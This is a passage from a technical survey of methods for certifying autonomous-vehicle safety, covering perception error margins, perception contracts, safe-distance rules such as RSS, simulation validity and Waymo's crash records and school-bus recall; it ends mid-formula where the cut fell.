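Even a car whose brakes behave exactly as modelled has to know how far away the obstacle is. The barrier h = d − 5 − v²/12 uses the true gap d, but the software has only an estimate of it, d̂, which a network calculates from camera images or lidar returns. Suppose the network overestimates the gap by 6 m. At 20 m/s the filter commands full braking when the gap appears to be 38.3 m, but the obstacle is really 32.3 m away. The car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

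√(20² − 2 × 6 × 32.3) ≈ 3.5 m/s.

Advocates of proof treat perception errors much as they treat doubts about the brakes, by putting a limit on the error and adding it to the safety margin. That limit is hard to establish because a proof about a network has to specify which images it covers, and nobody has a formal definition of every image that contains a pedestrian. Certified robustness doesn't provide one, because it covers only small changes to images already collected. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) add that the conditions in which learned perception works are poorly characterized, unlike those for traditional sensors.

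Lidar avoids part of the problem because it usually measures the distance to a single reflecting point to within a few centimetres, but a network often still has to decide which points belong to an obstacle. The lidar test of neural ODEs by Xiao and colleagues did not address this step, because the safety constraint used exact positions from other sources.

### A margin for a known error

Let ĥ be the value of the barrier calculated from the estimated gap. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the true h is at least ĥ − ε, and the filter can use that lower value:

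u ≤ −6 + 6(ĥ − ε)/v.

With ε = 6 m, a car at 20 m/s brakes fully when the estimated gap is 44.3 m. The true gap is then at least 38.3 m, so the car stops in time. If the network has underestimated the gap by 6 m, the obstacle is 50.3 m away and the car brakes fully 12 m earlier than it needs to. A sudden drop in the estimate can also make the formula give a braking value above 6 m/s², but this does no harm here because full braking keeps the true h constant whatever the estimated gap.

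Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to errors in the whole state. If x̂ is the estimated state, their filter requires

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

L₁ limits how quickly the part of ḣ that does not depend on the command can change with the state, L₂ does the same for α(h), and L₃ for the effect of the command. The last term grows with the command because the strength of the command's effect is uncertain. Dean and colleagues prove that the system stays in its safe set if the error never exceeds ε. When only the gap is uncertain, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 1 (with γ = 1), which gives the braking formula above.

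A single limit on the combined error can be very cautious. If the combined error in gap and speed can reach 6 units, and speeds go up to 20 m/s, the constants are 1, about 3.5 and 1/6. A car at 20 m/s then has to brake fully at an apparent gap of 71 m instead of 44 m. Separate limits on the error in each quantity are better where designers can set them.

Dean and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find how accurate perception must be for a given barrier. Their result places no limit on the command, so in the combined example an error of 6 counts as tolerable at 20 m/s, even though the filter would command braking at about 20 m/s² at the apparent edge of the safe set.

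They connect the required accuracy to the training data through an error limit of the form

Kr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training images from states within a distance r, K describes how fast the error can grow with that distance, and σ reflects the noise in the labels. If Kr is 1 m and σ is 5 m, 25 nearby images give a limit of 2 m and 100 give 1.5 m. Developers should therefore collect more images where the barrier tolerates less error. The formula comes from a particular class of regression methods, and Dean and colleagues acknowledge that most analyses of machine learning concern the average error, whereas safety depends on the error at each point.

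The test system was a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, viewed by a fixed virtual camera. A regression method simpler than a neural network learned from 800 labelled images to estimate the vehicle's position and tilt. From the same starting state, a robust filter with an assumed error limit of 0.2 kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary filter did not. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

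### Objects that the network misses

The theorem assumes that two different states never produce the same measurement. A hidden object breaks this assumption, because in thick fog an image of a road with an obstacle 60 m ahead may be identical to one of an empty road. Even when the object is visible, the network may fail to detect it. Miao and colleagues show a simulated scene in bad weather where the detector misses the vehicle ahead. The software then has no estimate of the gap and drives as if the road were clear, so no finite ε describes the error.

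A limit on how long a miss can last would solve the problem. If the network always detects an obstacle within half a second of the car reaching some known distance from it, a car moving at 20 m/s travels at most 10 m before detection. A known distance of at least 48.3 m would then be enough. A tracker helps similarly with brief misses after the first detection, as it did for altered stop signs in the 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues. But a limit on the length of a miss is also a claim about every image the car may encounter, and is as hard to prove as the original claim.

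### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates the network may return in each state. It is a map M from each true state x to a set of permitted estimates. In the definition Miao and colleagues use, it has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** N(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e in a stated range.
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every state x in R.

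Here R is a set of safe states that the car should never leave, N(x, e) is the network's estimate in state x under lighting and weather e, g is the controller, and f gives the next state. Conformance means that the network's estimates satisfy the contract, and correctness means that the car stays in R no matter which permitted estimate the controller receives.

Because M depends on the state, the permitted error can be smaller where accuracy matters more. For example, a car at 20 m/s must brake fully when the true gap is 38.3 m. If the estimate is always within 10% of the true gap, the car has to brake fully at an estimated 42.2 m. A constant bound ε that also covered obstacles 100 m away would have to be 10 m, and the car would have to brake fully at an estimated 48.3 m.

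The verification methods already described can prove correctness, because it depends only on the equations of motion and the controller. Conformance, however, concerns images. Miao and colleagues report that researchers have used contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight, but in the lane-keeping work, for example, they checked conformance only on data. They therefore proved that the car is safe if the network meets its contract, but have only test evidence that it does. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025), nobody had investigated what happens to such guarantees when the car's surroundings look different from those the contract was based on.

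### Correcting the estimate while driving

The software cannot look up M(x) on the road because it does not know the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract to find all the true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest one were real. With the 10% contract, an estimate of 42.2 m could come from any gap between 38.3 and 46.9 m, so the controller acts as if the gap were 38.3 m.

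They prove that the car stays in R if the network conforms to the contract and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The second condition holds for braking towards a stationary obstacle. It is doubtful for steering, because a sharp right turn that is safe for a car at the left edge of its lane could take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

To learn the reverse map, Miao and colleagues used a small Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give a range of answers. The data were about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states from three hours of simulated driving. They tested the correction on cruise control in CARLA, with separate networks detecting vehicles and lanes. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios.

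The car finished all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only the nine clear-weather ones with the networks. In the other 45, which had deliberately severe fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. The safe runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car was not just driving much more slowly.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the range the Bayesian network gave. On new test data, that range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If successive estimates were independent, the chance of 50 ranges in a row containing the true state would be about 1%. The theorem requires every range to contain the true state, so it probably applies to few of the 33 successes, which are better seen as test results.

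The controller also seems to have mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with the simplest, although all three were tested with the same networks, roads and weather. Some controllers may tolerate occasional violations of the contract better than others.

### Replacing the camera with a model

Another approach is to train a generative model to generate the image a camera would capture in a given state, then connect it to the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion. The inputs to this chain are the state and a few numbers that represent other variation between images, so reachability tools can analyse it without considering every possible image.

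Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that tries to detect their fakes. Their variation comes from random numbers with no physical meaning, so no one can tell which weather is covered by a proof over a range of those numbers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. The proof allows these inputs to change at every time step, which is a harsher test than real lighting.

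Akinwande and colleagues' main test is close to the running example. A car in CARLA has to stop for a stationary obstacle, starting from gaps of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s. A network estimates the gap from 32 × 32 pixel images, and the controller receives the exact speed. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their program first runs simulations to find a crash. If it finds none, it tries several kinds of reachability analysis, some working forwards from the start and others backwards from the crash. The table compares the results with those of the best earlier verifier.

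| Camera model | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

About 35% of the cells fail, but most of these failures probably reflect the limits of the brakes, not errors by the network. If a collision means a gap of zero, the car could not stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states even at its maximum deceleration of about 7.9 m/s².

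Only the analysis of the less realistic camera model is complete. That model, a greyscale GAN, scored 0.449 for structural similarity on new images from the simulator, where 1 means identical images. The colour world model scored 0.823, but 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells in its analysis have not yet been processed. The colour test also replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a simpler one. In about 10 GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original, although the original's distance errors were less than half as large (0.17 m against 0.38 m on average). At present, developers may have to accept a less accurate perception network to get one they can verify.

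Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the camera model and that no formal result links this model to the simulated camera it replaces. A real camera would be even further removed from the model. If the model never generates an image of a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, the proof does not cover that case.

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use geometry to model the camera instead of learning the model. They consider flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. The laws of perspective determine where each corner appears in the image, and every pixel inside the resulting outline is white. This gives the exact ideal image for any camera position and angle.

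They use these images to train a network that estimates the camera's position, then test it on a regular grid of positions and angles. For a road sign, the grid had about 1.58 million points, 50 mm and 5° apart. The largest position error on the grid was 375.4 mm. To cover the positions in between, they add an allowance that depends on how fast the image can change as the camera moves and how fast the network's answer can change with the image:

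50 × (0.165 + 1) + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm.

The same method gives a limit of 21.8° for the angles. The calculation depends heavily on the image limit, which needs care because a tiny movement can switch a pixel in a black-and-white image.

Of these approaches, only this one derives an error limit from the geometry of the scene, but the limit applies to a sign 0.35 to 1.5 m from the camera, fully in view, with little clutter around it. At 1.5 m, an error of 0.43 m is 29% of the distance, and the braking car needs a distance estimate at 38 m or more. The limit is also a poor guide to typical accuracy. The certified network's median position error for the sign was 57 mm, while the best classical method had a median error of about 4 mm in the 84% of cases it could solve. No formula gives the outline of a pedestrian, because pedestrians vary in shape, posture and clothing.

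### Error limits from data

Without a geometric model, developers have to estimate the error limit from labelled images, so the proof depends on sampling. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that some perception contracts use conformal prediction, which calculates a limit for the next error from past errors without assuming any particular distribution.

Suppose a developer measures how much the network overestimates the gap in each of 99 images and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 95th value is 2.1 m. If the next image comes from the same conditions as the first 99, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no more than 2.1 m. With that margin added, a car at 20 m/s brakes fully at an estimated gap of 40.4 m instead of 38.3 m.

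The 95% probability applies to a single image. At 20 frames a second, the limit could fail once a second on average. To cover all 60 frames of a three-second stop with 95% probability, the developer could allow each frame a failure probability of 0.05/60. But that takes at least 1,199 images, and the margin becomes the largest error among them. A better method is to record 99 complete stops and rank them by their worst error, since the barrier has to hold throughout the stop.

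The 95% is also an average over conditions. If one image in 20 shows fog, the limit could fail on every foggy image and still hold 95% of the time. Missed obstacles are a similar problem. A developer can count a miss as an infinite error, but if the network misses 3% of obstacles, the misses all fit within the permitted 5% and the limit is still 2.1 m.

The method also guarantees nothing under conditions that differ from those in the data, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose the overestimates on clear days follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.3 m. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the 2.1 m limit holds for only 79% of images. If fog also adds 2 m to the average overestimate, the limit holds for only 52%. The car still uses the same margin, and the calculation does not detect the change.

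### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues address distribution shift by making the match between old and new conditions part of the guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. **Build a model from data.** They divide the possible states and estimates into small cells and count how often each estimate occurs in each state. Suppose the network badly overestimates the gap in 4 of 200 images taken at about 40 m. The true rate is then between about 0.5% and 5%, with 95% confidence. The model stores this interval instead of a single probability, which makes it an interval Markov decision process.
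2. **Verify the model.** A program called a model checker chooses the worst probabilities within all the intervals and calculates how likely the system is to complete its task safely.
3. **Validate the model elsewhere.** They collect estimates in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the true rates there still lie within the old intervals.

The result is a guarantee with two probabilities, such as 70% confidence that at least 69% of runs in the new environment will be safe. A regulator can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the car and how much from the unfamiliar surroundings.

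Peper and colleagues first tried this on a simulated vehicle heading for a point whose position it could measure only with noise. From the furthest starting point, the method guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs, and all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the cells raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to almost 100%. The validation confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four new sets of runs under the original conditions. It was zero in ten environments with a large constant measurement error, where at most about half the runs succeeded.

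This shows that the method can detect large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether those environments fell outside the model. They also report the median confidence across all cells, while their theorem covers only the most conservative version, which uses the lowest confidence. The median can be high even if the network fails in a few cells, and for a car those could be the ones just before a collision.

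Peper and colleagues' second test used images of a car that has to climb a steep hill. The method guaranteed success with a probability of 99.9%, but the published examples start only a few time steps from the goal and at or near top speed. They say scale is the main limitation, because the models become large even with two state variables.

### How far the demonstrations are from the road

The table shows how limited the tests have been.

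| Work | Task | Images | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Balancing a Segway | Fixed virtual camera | Position and tilt |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking for one obstacle | 32 × 32 pixels, simulated | Lighting and weather |
| Peper and colleagues | Climbing a hill | Simulated view from the side | Random noise |
| Miao and colleagues | Following one vehicle | Simulated road scenes | Six kinds of weather, three roads |
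| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Locating a known flat object | 640 × 480, black and white, partly real | Camera position, limited clutter |

None of these tests used lidar. Miao and colleagues mention a method that learns a barrier directly from readings of sensors such as lidar, but a learned barrier needs its own proof. An ordinary 1920 × 1080 camera produces about 2,000 times as many pixels as the images in the braking test. Extra state variables add as much computation here as they do for learned barriers. Adding the speed of a moving vehicle ahead as a variable with 100 values would increase the computation for the greyscale benchmark to about 100,000 GPU-hours, even if each cell were no harder to check. None of the tests included a street where pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars partly hid one another.

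A more convincing test would start with a published contract for a real camera or lidar system, stating how large the distance error may be and how late a detection may come for each type of object. Independent testers would then drive towards real obstacles in cities and weather that the developers had not used, measuring the true distance with surveying equipment. They should treat each approach as one trial, because successive frames are too alike to be independent, and count every missed or late detection as a violation.

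By the 3/n rule, developers would need three million approaches without a violation to show that violations occur in fewer than one approach in a million. Plain sampling needs as many runs to test the whole car. The proof therefore leaves the problem of rare events unsolved, but it reduces what developers have to retest. They can replace the planner without repeating the approaches if the sensors and the safety filter stay the same and the new planner keeps the car within the conditions already tested.

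## What each method assumes about other road users

Other road users can cause a crash even when a car has perfect brakes and exact sensors, so every safety claim about driving includes assumptions about their behaviour. A proof assumes limits on that behaviour, such as how hard the driver ahead can brake. A sampling estimate assumes how often each behaviour occurs. An adversarial search assumes which behaviours count as a fair test, because without limits it can always produce a crash, for example by having a truck hit the side of the car.

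### A formula for the safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write such limits down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if another car swerves into it, and a car that avoided all such situations would have to stay parked. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They base this on the duty in tort law to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

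For two cars in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and must then brake at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. With the symbols changed, this is the condition in the two-car theorem that Prebet and colleagues proved.

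Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s. The rear car covers 10.4 m before it starts to brake and reaches 21.5 m/s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The rear car then needs a gap of 43.2 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², or 23.9 m if it brakes at 6 m/s². The table shows how the gap changes with the front car's braking limit.

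| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² (m) | Gap if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 | 23.9 |
| 10 m/s² | 48.2 | 28.9 |
| Stops instantly | 68.2 | 48.9 |

The 48.9 m gap in the bottom row requires no assumption about the driver ahead, but it would nearly halve the road's capacity. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour at that gap, compared with about 2,500 at 23.9 m.

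Assuming too low a limit on the front car's braking can cause a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 23.9 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car accelerates during its half-second response time, it hits the front car at 7.7 m/s. If it holds its speed, it stops about half a metre short. The rear car cannot determine how well the front car's brakes work, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads if necessary.

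### Blame, and a world without crashes

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below d_min, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The gap is safe when the car sets off, and a proper response ends each dangerous situation without a collision, so the next one also begins from a safe gap.

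Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash, and this is not always the driver behind. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill or reverses suddenly into a parking space, its driver may be to blame by common sense, and the RSS definitions are meant to reflect that. When two cars meet head-on in a lane, both must brake, but the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the safe gap is 117 m.

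It follows that if all drivers respond properly and stay within the assumed limits, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and say it extends to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars following one another, with a KeYmaera X proof that they do not collide along the direction of travel. The paper also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so researchers can compare the model with simulated traffic.

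Some people drive drunk or look at their phones, so the condition for utopia, that everyone follows the RSS rules, is never met on real roads. The result is still useful because it shows that the rules do not contradict one another. A car can calculate the acceleration that each neighbour allows and use the lowest. This works only because RSS never tells a car to speed up when somebody approaches from behind. In the two-car theorem, the fallback in that case is to accelerate, which would conflict with braking for a third car in front. RSS avoids the conflict by making the driver behind responsible, so it cannot guarantee that nobody will hit the ego car from behind.

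### Can anyone define correct driving?

O'Kelly and colleagues think attempts to assign blame in advance will fail. In their example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and whether it is at fault depends on how much the manoeuvre endangers others and whether the rules forbid it. They describe correctness as "a concept defined by its exceptions". Each exception makes the specification longer, exceptions can contradict one another, and people disagree about fault.

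RSS addresses this example with the last of its five "common sense" rules, which requires a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another to do so. The car must therefore run the red light if the junction is clear. Otherwise, it has to predict what the crossing traffic will do. Suppose another car is 30 m from the junction and approaching at 15 m/s. If its driver takes 0.5 s to respond, it needs 26 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s², but 36 m at 4 m/s². Whether the first car predicts that running the light would cause another accident depends on which braking rate its designer assumes.

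Another weakness of RSS, according to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that it expresses the motion of the cars in equations but not its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive the rules' consequences. The paper rewrites the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It leaves out general traffic law, such as the rules on red lights.

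O'Kelly and colleagues are right that nobody has a complete definition of correct driving, but their method still needs a partial one, which is its safety measure. If that measure is time to collision, a close but harmless pass counts as dangerous, and running a red light on an empty road does not.

### How realistic simulated traffic is

O'Kelly and colleagues say that a failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate P₀, the distribution of traffic situations. They trained a neural network on recorded highway traffic to estimate it, and they cite earlier work in which the same kind of network matched recorded drivers on speed, acceleration, hard braking and collision rate. That is reasonable evidence for ordinary driving on that highway, but weaker evidence for emergencies, because recordings contain so few. If nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² in 100,000 recorded encounters,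 the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, by the 3/n rule. An estimate of crashes caused by such braking would be equally uncertain, however many simulations the tester ran.

A matching crash rate can also be misleading. In the simulated Mcity tests of Autoware.Universe, the human drivers' crash rate matched the real one partly because the researchers had fitted the model to it. An independent test would have to check the model's predictions of something they had not fitted, such as the rate of near misses or the mix of crash types. A simulator that produces too few rear-end crashes and too many junction crashes can match the total crash rate and still make the less safe car look safer.

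Recordings of human traffic cannot show how people react to an automated car, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from this limitation that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. In their example, a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software. A new version then makes an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million cases, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator's validation against the old version did not test how simulated drivers respond to that manoeuvre.

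Developers therefore cannot validate a simulator once and trust it for every later version of the driving software. Simulation is still useful, because they can look for unusual manoeuvres in the new version and study those separately. The same problem applies to RSS. A confused driver may brake harder than the limit RSS assumes, and blaming that driver under the rules would not prevent the crash.

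### Whether adversarial traffic leaves a way out

A crash found by an adversarial search reveals a fault only if a better driver could have avoided it. Limiting each action to what people can physically do does not guarantee that the crash was avoidable. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 10 m ahead at 15 m/s. If the other car holds its speed, the ego car, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², needs a gap of 4.6 m. If the other car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car needs 29.3 m and cannot avoid a crash by braking.

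A tester could use RSS to exclude such cases, since one of its rules forbids reckless cut-ins. The other car would have to leave 34.8 m under the safe-distance formula. But drivers often cut in closer than that, and a search that excluded all closer cut-ins would miss dangers that a good driver handles every day. Letting people behave as they usually do creates a different problem. The pedestrians in the stress test by Koren and colleagues held their course on average, whatever the car did, so they didn't try to avoid being hit.

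Replaying each crash with a competent reference driver would be a more direct check, but Geng and colleagues did not report doing this. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, did something similar when it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the reconstructions are accurate, the second driver could have avoided most of these crashes, but the result comes from Waymo's own simulations. In other tests, Waymo compares its car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. That model would also work as a reference driver for adversarial crashes.

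### Crash records of driverless fleets

Measuring crashes in real traffic requires no model of other road users. Waymo is the only large operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the same types of road. It adjusts the crash rate for human drivers to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people do not report.

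*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The preprint compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, so the researchers read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

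| Outcome | Comparison by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
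| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from its crash counts with the human rates taken as exact, so they leave out any error in those rates. The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference.

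*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's fleet. Waymo's vehicles had injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions 96% less often than human drivers did (interval 87 to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

The IIHS comparison depends on the researchers' judgement, since they excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. But they would have to have misjudged about 140 of those 308 to erase the difference from human drivers. The injury figures somewhat overstate Waymo's advantage because nearly half its cars in the remaining 64 crashes were empty. The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, while Austin had too few crashes for a useful comparison.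 Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe".

The types of crash matter more for the dispute about methods. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, with an uncertainty interval from 65% less to 3% more. These figures show no sign that automated driving confuses the drivers behind, but other improvements could be hiding a small effect.

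Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the likely main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. If they are right, a car proven never to cause a crash would still have been in at least 54 of them. Testers using sampling would have to predict all 64, including other drivers' errors.

Nobody can make the same comparison for other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall.

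### A rule broken without a sensor fault

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA described one incident in which a car crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing for the recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused the problem until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault, and said that the sensors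 for detecting people remained fully functional.

The fault therefore lay in how the car modeled another road user and prioritized two sensible rules. O'Kelly and colleagues had this kind of exception in mind. A safe-distance rule would not have stopped the car, because a car can pass a stationary bus without coming too close to it. A simulation that counted only collisions would have recorded the drive as safe.

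Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a case in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a traffic model trained on recordings of that street would treat passing as normal.

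NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Operators could test the assumptions behind a proof by publishing how often other road users exceed the assumed limits. If Waymo's 271 million miles contained no case of a driver ahead braking harder than 8 m/s², that would show with 95% confidence that such braking happens less than once in 90 million miles. Operators would have to set the limits before counting, and include reckless cut-ins and people stepping out from behind parked cars.

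Testers who rely on simulation could publish predictions for a new city or software version before deployment. Checking these predictions against injury crashes would be slow, because at Waymo's current rate it takes about 150 million miles to collect the 100 crashes needed for 10% accuracy. Hard braking and near misses are more common, so they could expose a poor traffic model much sooner. For adversarial tests, the useful figure is the share of crashes that an agreed reference driver avoids in the same situation.

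Data cannot determine how much caution is reasonable. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at up to 30 km/h can stop for a child who steps out 10 m ahead. If the child may step out only 5 m ahead, the limit is 19 km/h. Regulators or courts have to decide which distance a careful driver must allow for.

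## Which safety properties each method can certify

A developer cannot offer a regulator the same kind of safety claim for everything the car does. Researchers have proofs for some tasks. For others, they have a probability with a confidence level, a certified perturbation size, or only a list of failures found in testing. The table shows which of these each group of methods can currently provide.

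| Property | Proof about the car's motion | Sampling | Adversarial search or network certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | Yes, with no time limit, for known braking limits and exact measurements | Probability of a crash in simulated traffic | Crashes from safe starting states |
| Keeping the lane | Yes, if position errors stay within a stated bound | Share of safe runs in simulated weather | Steering errors; output bounds too wide to use |
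| Fixed obstacle or parking | Yes, for small controllers, short periods and narrow starting ranges | Rate of dangerous commands under sensor noise | Dangerous commands ruled out in single recorded scenes |
| Overtaking and merging | Only with exact positions and limits on other cars' motion | Probability of a violation in one scenario | Crashes after cut-ins |
| Pedestrians crossing | Only with limits on how pedestrians move | Probability of a violation in one scenario | Collisions with simulated pedestrians |
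| Signs and objects | None | Error rate on labelled images | Certified perturbation size; successful attacks |
| Collision rate of the whole car | None | Yes, with a confidence level | Failures without a rate |

### Keeping a gap to the car ahead

This property has the strongest claim, Prebet and colleagues' two-car theorem. The theorem assumes a straight lane, known limits on both cars' acceleration and braking, and exact values for the gap and speeds.

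A developer who cannot justify those assumptions for a complete driving system can still get a probability. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, tested Interfuser, the end-to-end system with a safety controller that Sahu and colleagues also attacked. Their method, QuantiVA, works on one traffic scenario at a time:

1. Describe the scenario by up to 12 numbers, such as the other vehicle's speed and the density of the fog. Eight of them concern the weather.
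2. Simulate many combinations θ of these numbers and record ρ(θ), the smallest distance between the ego car and any other road user during the run. The requirement is that ρ(θ) is at least 0.2 m.
3. Train a small network f, with two layers of 50 neurons, to predict ρ(θ) from θ.
4. Simulate K new combinations and record the largest prediction error, λ.
5. Use a network verifier to check that f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 for every θ in the range.

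The verifier can handle f because f is tiny, whereas Interfuser is far too large. A statistical theorem then links the two. If

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1),

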